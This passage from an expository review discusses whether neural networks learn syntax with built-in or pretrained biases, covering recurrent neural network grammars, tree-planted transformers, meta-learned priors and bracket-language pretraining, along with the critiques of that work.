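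Mitchell and Bowers's experiment cannot distinguish an absent bias from a soft one, because 40 passes through 90 million words would overcome most soft preferences. Learning curves are better suited to the question, and in most of the experiments with small transformers they show that real languages are easier to learn than shuffled ones. That supports a soft bias but does not explain why some rules seem to be absent from every human language, since a mild preference should allow occasional exceptions. Ziv and colleagues themselves mention the possibility that small differences in learnability can grow as each generation learns from the one before.

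None of these preferences has to involve phrase structure. In 2025 the linguist Tim Hunter objected that Kallini and colleagues had not compared their impossible languages with languages whose rules depend on phrase structure. In their control language the marker comes directly after the verb, which a learner can also describe by position, as zero words after the verb. GPT-2 may therefore have preferred a short distance to a long one, without any preference for structure. Hunter proposed new pairs of languages to separate these two preferences. For example, one language could place the marker after a complete phrase and the other after a fixed number of words, with the same average distance in both. Kallini and Potts consider the question worth pursuing and ask which kinds of network would learn the phrase-based language more easily.

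## Building linguists' constraints into networks

Designers can build a preference for rules about phrases into a network by having it construct phrases as it works, or by rewarding it for relating words the way a phrase tree does. They can also keep the design unchanged and first train the network on something other than English, so that it starts learning English with weights that already favour certain rules. In *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, Linzen (2018) asks whether children's input is insufficient without a proposed innate constraint, and whether the constraint helps. Most of the experiments so far concerned the first question, while adding constraints to networks tests the second.

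### Writing a sentence and its tree together

Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars*, designed a network that generates a sentence and its phrase tree together. It keeps the parts built so far on a stack, a list where it adds and removes items only at one end. At each step, a recurrent network reads the stack and assigns a probability to each possible action. *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019) describes a simplified version with two actions. SHIFT writes a word and puts it on the stack. REDUCE takes the last two items off, combines their vectors into one, and puts the result back. The network could write *boys near Mary sing* as follows.

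| Step | Action | Items on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SHIFT | *boys* |
| 2 | SHIFT | *boys*, *near* |
| 3 | SHIFT | *boys*, *near*, *Mary* |
| 4 | REDUCE | *boys*, (*near Mary*) |
| 5 | REDUCE | (*boys* (*near Mary*)) |
| 6 | SHIFT | (*boys* (*near Mary*)), *sing* |
| 7 | REDUCE | ((*boys* (*near Mary*)) *sing*) |

When the network chooses between *sing* and *sings* at step 6, the stack holds the whole subject as a single vector, and *Mary* is no longer a separate item. A subject of any length ends up as one item next to the verb, though the network still has to learn that *boys near Mary* is plural because *boys* is. REDUCE closely resembles the linguists' Merge, so this design is much closer to universal grammar than gates or attention are.

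Dyer and colleagues found that their network predicted English and Chinese text better than the best sequential recurrent networks of the time. In 2018 Adhiguna Kuncoro and colleagues found that the design also made fewer subject-verb agreement errors than an ordinary recurrent network when several nouns that differed in number from the subject came before the verb. Information about phrases improved accuracy only when the syntax tree determined how the network combined the words.

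Such gains hardly affect average word prediction, because the difficult cases are rare. Linzen notes that 95% of the agreement relations in Wikipedia have no noun of the wrong number between the subject and the verb, and that only 0.25% have three or more such nouns.

The main drawback of the original design is that it learns from sentences paired with their trees. People have to draw these trees, so the collections are expensive and usually too small to show, for example, which verbs take which kinds of object. The probability of a sentence is also harder to calculate, because it means adding up the probabilities of every tree the sentence could have. With two branches at each joint, a four-word sentence has five possible trees and a 20-word sentence has about 1.8 billion, so designers estimate the sum from a sample of trees. In 2019 Baroni wrote that networks with a built-in preference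 for trees had not yet proved useful as general language processors.

For the debate about children, the supplied trees are a more serious problem than the computation. A child hears words and has to work out how they group into phrases. The tree-structured networks that did so well on English questions were given this structure, so they show only that a learner that already has the right trees finds the right rule.

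### Trees that networks find for themselves

In 2018 Adina Williams, Andrew Drozdov and Samuel Bowman studied networks that had to group words into trees without being given example trees. The networks learned to group words only through training to classify sentences by meaning. One of the two designs did better at this task than comparable networks that used trees from a conventional parser. But its groupings varied with the random starting weights, were flatter than the usual trees, and matched no linguistic theory that Williams and her co-authors knew of. Baroni takes this as a sign that networks may solve linguistic tasks in ways linguists don't expect.

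The result also matters for theories that attribute most of syntax to Merge. These networks could join any two neighbouring units and then join the results, but they did not find the phrases linguists identify. Either a learner needs further constraints on what to join, or the task did too little to favour the right phrases. *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* changes the task. A second network proposes trees for each sentence, and training adjusts both networks to make the text more probable. The designers still require every sentence to have a tree, but they no longer supply it.

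### Trees in a transformer's attention

In 2024, Ryo Yoshida and colleagues built trees into a transformer with the Tree-Planted Transformer, which does not output them. They used dependency trees, in which each word attaches to the word it depends on. In *boys near Mary sing*, *Mary* attaches to *near*, *near* to *boys*, and *boys* to *sing*. In the tree, *sing* is therefore one step from *boys*, two from *near* and three from *Mary*, although in the sentence *Mary* is the closest of the three to *sing* and *boys* is the farthest.

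An ordinary transformer learns from text alone how much attention to give each word. The tree-planted version also gets a training signal that favours attention between words that are close in the tree. If the desired match score falls by 1 with each step in the tree, the softmax gives target weights of about 0.67 for *boys*, 0.24 for *near* and 0.09 for *Mary*. Training needs a parser to supply these distances, but the finished network runs without one, as fast as an ordinary transformer. Yoshida and colleagues found that the tree-planted version did better than ordinary transformers on a collection of grammar tests.

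### Learning to learn small languages

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, changed a network's initial weights rather than how it works. They drew on a Bayesian learner by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi, which gives every possible rule a starting probability, called its prior, and revises that probability with each example. That learner can pick up many artificial languages from ten or fewer strings, but it is too slow to learn from millions of words of English. McCoy and Griffiths tried to transfer a similar prior to an LSTM.

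McCoy and Griffiths defined a prior over small languages. Each language combines a few operations, such as joining strings, choosing between them, repeating them, and coordinating two parts of a string. Repeating AB end to end gives AB, ABAB, ABABAB. Inserting each new copy inside the last gives AB, AABB, AAABBB, the same pattern as aⁿbⁿ. Languages that need fewer operations are more probable. They drew 25,000 languages from this prior.

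For each language, they copied the network, trained the copy on up to 200 strings and tested it on 1,000 more. They then adjusted the original network's weights in the direction that would have reduced the copy's error after its training:

M ← M − γ∇L(M′).

M stands for the original weights, M′ for the copy's weights after training, and L(M′) for the copy's error on the test strings. The gradient ∇ shows how small changes in M affect that error, and γ sets the size of the adjustment.

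For example, suppose a network has one weight, whose ideal value is 2 for one language and 4 for another, and that training on a few strings moves the weight halfway to the ideal. A network that starts at 0 reaches 1 for the first language and 2 for the second, so it misses by 1 and 2. A network that starts at 3 reaches 2.5 and 3.5, so it misses by only 0.5 each time. The procedure therefore moves the starting weight towards 3, halfway between the two ideals.

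McCoy and Griffiths then tested the network on 56 artificial languages that it had not been trained on. They scored it by comparing its 25 most probable strings with the 25 most probable strings in the language. The network needed about as few examples as the Bayesian learner, while an LSTM with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. It took at most five minutes per language, compared with up to seven days for the Bayesian learner. Ordinary training on all 25,000 languages pooled worked much worse. The method was also less effective for transformers, so the architecture still mattered.

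### From small languages to English

McCoy and Griffiths next trained the network on 8.6 million words of English speech to children. The small languages had at most ten symbols and the English text had 17,096 different words, so the researchers gave the network new random vectors for the words and kept its other weights. The table compares the network's perplexity with that of an LSTM that started with random weights. The last two rows come from the paper's 2023 preprint.

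| Share of the text | Hidden units | Random start | Trained start |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,024 | 19.75 | 19.66 |
| Half | 1,024 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| One thirty-second | 64 | 57.4 | 51.2 |

When the networks were trained on all the text, the advantage was tiny but consistent over 40 runs. It was much larger for a small network trained on about 270,000 words, which fits the idea that a bias matters most when data are scarce. But large networks trained on very little text hardly benefited. McCoy and Griffiths suspect that a large network needs a fair amount of English to adapt weights that it learned from such different material.

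On four collections of sentence pairs, the trained start raised average accuracy by about 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points. In two of them, much of the gain came from sentences with repeated phrases, such as *The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue*. Without these sentences, one gain disappeared and the other shrank to half a percentage point.

To test whether the network had acquired the intended prior, McCoy and Griffiths reran the procedure without the repetition operation. As they had predicted, the resulting network was worse at artificial languages that need repetition. It was also worse on average at repeated phrases in English, but so was a network trained without the operation that synchronises two parts. They conclude that the method reliably transfers the intended bias to similar languages but has less predictable effects on English.

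### A preference for simple rules, or a counter?

A network can start with useful weights without a bias toward simple rules. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) built their own set of 5,000 languages and varied how often the network trained on simple or complex ones. The mix made no clear difference to how well the network later learned new languages. Training on a single language such as aⁿbⁿ, with the symbols reassigned each time, helped at least as much as training on all 5,000.

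If the network were acquiring a prior that matched its practice languages, practice on one language should have biased it toward that language alone. Goodale and colleagues think it instead acquires a reusable mechanism, in this case a counter. Two further results support this. Practice on languages that need no counting helped little, and GRUs, which cannot count the way LSTMs do, gained nothing from any of the practice. Goodale and colleagues did not look inside the networks for a counter, so the evidence is indirect, but it is hard to reconcile with a general preference for simplicity. The evidence is compatible with McCoy and Griffiths's test without repetition, since removing an operation also removes practice with the mechanism it requires.

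A *Comment* on McCoy and Griffiths's paper by Well, Tarshish and colleagues (August 2026) objects to calling the result a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning, whereas this procedure chooses only the starting weights, which ordinary training can then move anywhere. With 10 or 100 training strings, McCoy and Griffiths had gone through them only 6 to 15 times. When Well and colleagues went through them about 55 times, the networks increasingly fitted the training strings at the expense of new ones.

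They also found that the original score missed a weakness, because the 25 most probable strings are mostly short and often appear in training. They tested whether the network ended longer aⁿbⁿ strings at the right point.

| Training strings | Largest n in training | Largest n ended correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 38 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 45 |

The Bayesian learner found the exact rule from 1,000 strings, so it would be right for any n. After the same training, the network scored perfectly on the 25 most probable strings but failed when n exceeded 38, and more data barely helped. An LSTM can represent the exact rule, so the architecture doesn't explain the failure.

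Well and colleagues are right that the network did not become a Bayesian learner. But starting weights that lead a network from four a's to 51 are still a useful inductive bias, though a less exact one than McCoy and Griffiths intended.

### Brackets before English

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used a simpler procedure with transformers. They trained a network to predict the next symbol in an artificial language, then continued training it on ordinary English text. They compared four artificial languages.

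| Language | Example | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket | ((())) | nested |
| Many kinds, nested | ([{}]) | nested |
| Many kinds, crossing | ([{])} | every bracket closes, but pairs may cross |
| Copying | 123123 | the second half repeats the first |

Hu and colleagues expected the most helpful language to have dependencies like those of natural language and a rule that transformers can extend to longer strings. The crossing brackets meet both conditions, and they worked best. The nested brackets of many kinds came second. Copying did not improve the prediction of English, and random strings made it worse. Too much training on brackets also made it worse, and even the crossing brackets helped most in small amounts.

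The largest network, which had a billion weights, trained on 1.63 billion tokens of English without brackets. When it trained first on about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets, it predicted English equally well after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English. Artificial strings helped less when they copied the frequencies of short bracket sequences but not the rule that every bracket must close.

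In a smaller network, Hu and colleagues identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for the bracket task. After training the network on English, they switched off the other half. The network did better on English with only the bracket heads than with only the other half or a random half. It had therefore reused mechanisms from the bracket task for English. Accuracy on the BLiMP sentence pairs rose overall but fell for some kinds of grammar.

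This bias differs somewhat from the one linguists posit. Phrase trees are nested, but crossing brackets helped more than nested ones. A learner can check crossing brackets by keeping a separate count for each kind, without remembering how they nest, so part of the benefit may come from counting, as Goodale and colleagues propose for LSTMs. The bias also reduces the text a network needs only from 1.6 billion tokens to 1.1 billion, which is still far more than a child hears.

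### Help where the stimulus is poor

In February 2026, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues tested such biases on four poverty-of-the-stimulus cases. They trained small transformers on 10 million words, a child-scale amount, without direct examples of the relevant rules. One version was first trained on crossing brackets, another was a Tree-Planted Transformer, and a third had a bias toward recent words that faded during training, similar to Elman's growing memory. A fourth combined the bracket training with the fading bias.

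On three broad collections of grammar tests, the Tree-Planted Transformer consistently did best, followed by the networks with the fading preference. On the four poverty-of-the-stimulus cases, the differences were smaller and less consistent, and no bias helped with everything. Trees helped with questions and reflexives but not with islands, where the combination of brackets and a fading preference did help.

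The gain on questions is still notable, because more text and direct examples had barely helped. The rule for questions refers to the main clause, and a dependency tree marks the main verb. However, the trees came from a parser trained on sentences analysed by people, so this network drew on more than its 10 million words. Yang and colleagues also trained this network on single sentences, but trained the other biased networks on longer stretches of text. The tests consist of single sentences, which may explain some of its advantage.

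General grammar tests are a poor guide to which constraints would solve the nativists' problem. They mostly cover patterns with plenty of evidence in the training text, and a bias can help a network learn those patterns faster without determining what it learns where evidence is missing. Yang and colleagues caution that they tried only one version of each bias, with fixed settings, and that children may need several biases together. Their results are stronger evidence against these particular additions than against innate syntax in general.

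### Innate to the task, learned before it

These methods make it hard to say what is innate in a network. *Rethinking Innateness* classes innate weight values as representational innateness, the kind it considers least plausible in the brain. McCoy and Griffiths's LSTM has about 17 million weights between its word vectors, and all of them have useful values before training on English begins. For a learner of English, this is the closest that any of these networks comes to representational innateness. But the network learned those values from strings, by the same kind of weight adjustment it later used for English. Whether they count as innate depends on whether we start the network's history with the small languages or with English.

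The procedure also bears on the argument from the number of genes, because a few operations and a training method determined all 17 million values, apart from random choices. But the network had to train on 25,000 languages to reach those values. A child's genes would have to produce such values another way, and McCoy and Griffiths do not propose one. They use the method only to create a learner with a chosen bias, and do not claim that people acquired their biases this way or store them as starting weights.

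Networks with built-in trees also blur the line between innate and learned structure. The designer fixes the operations in advance, as a nativist would expect, but the trees come with the training sentences. A child born with the ability to build phrases would still have to learn which words form phrases in English, whereas the Tree-Planted Transformer gets this information from a parser.

*Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, another comment on McCoy and Griffiths's paper, compares the transferred prior to a universal grammar and argues that the simulations do not support the claim of rapid learning. The comparison overstates how specific the prior is to language, since joining, choosing and repeating apply to any sequence. McCoy and Griffiths did, however, select their operations with language in mind. They could not simply adopt the original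 Bayesian learner's operations, because about 94% of the languages these produced contained only one string. Kirsh's objection applies again, because some of the designers' knowledge went into the set of practice languages.

Even complete success would show only that a bias is sufficient, because children might reach the same grammar with a different one. Goodale and colleagues' results support this possibility, since very different sets of practice languages gave LSTMs similar advantages. McCoy and Griffiths suggest giving different networks different candidate biases, training them all on what children hear, and checking which one learns most like a child. Errors would be especially informative, because learners that all reach the right grammar may still make different ones. Linzen reports that in early experiments on English questions, networks with trees made mistakes like children's,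 while ordinary encoder-decoders produced questions that differed from children's even when they chose the right auxiliary.
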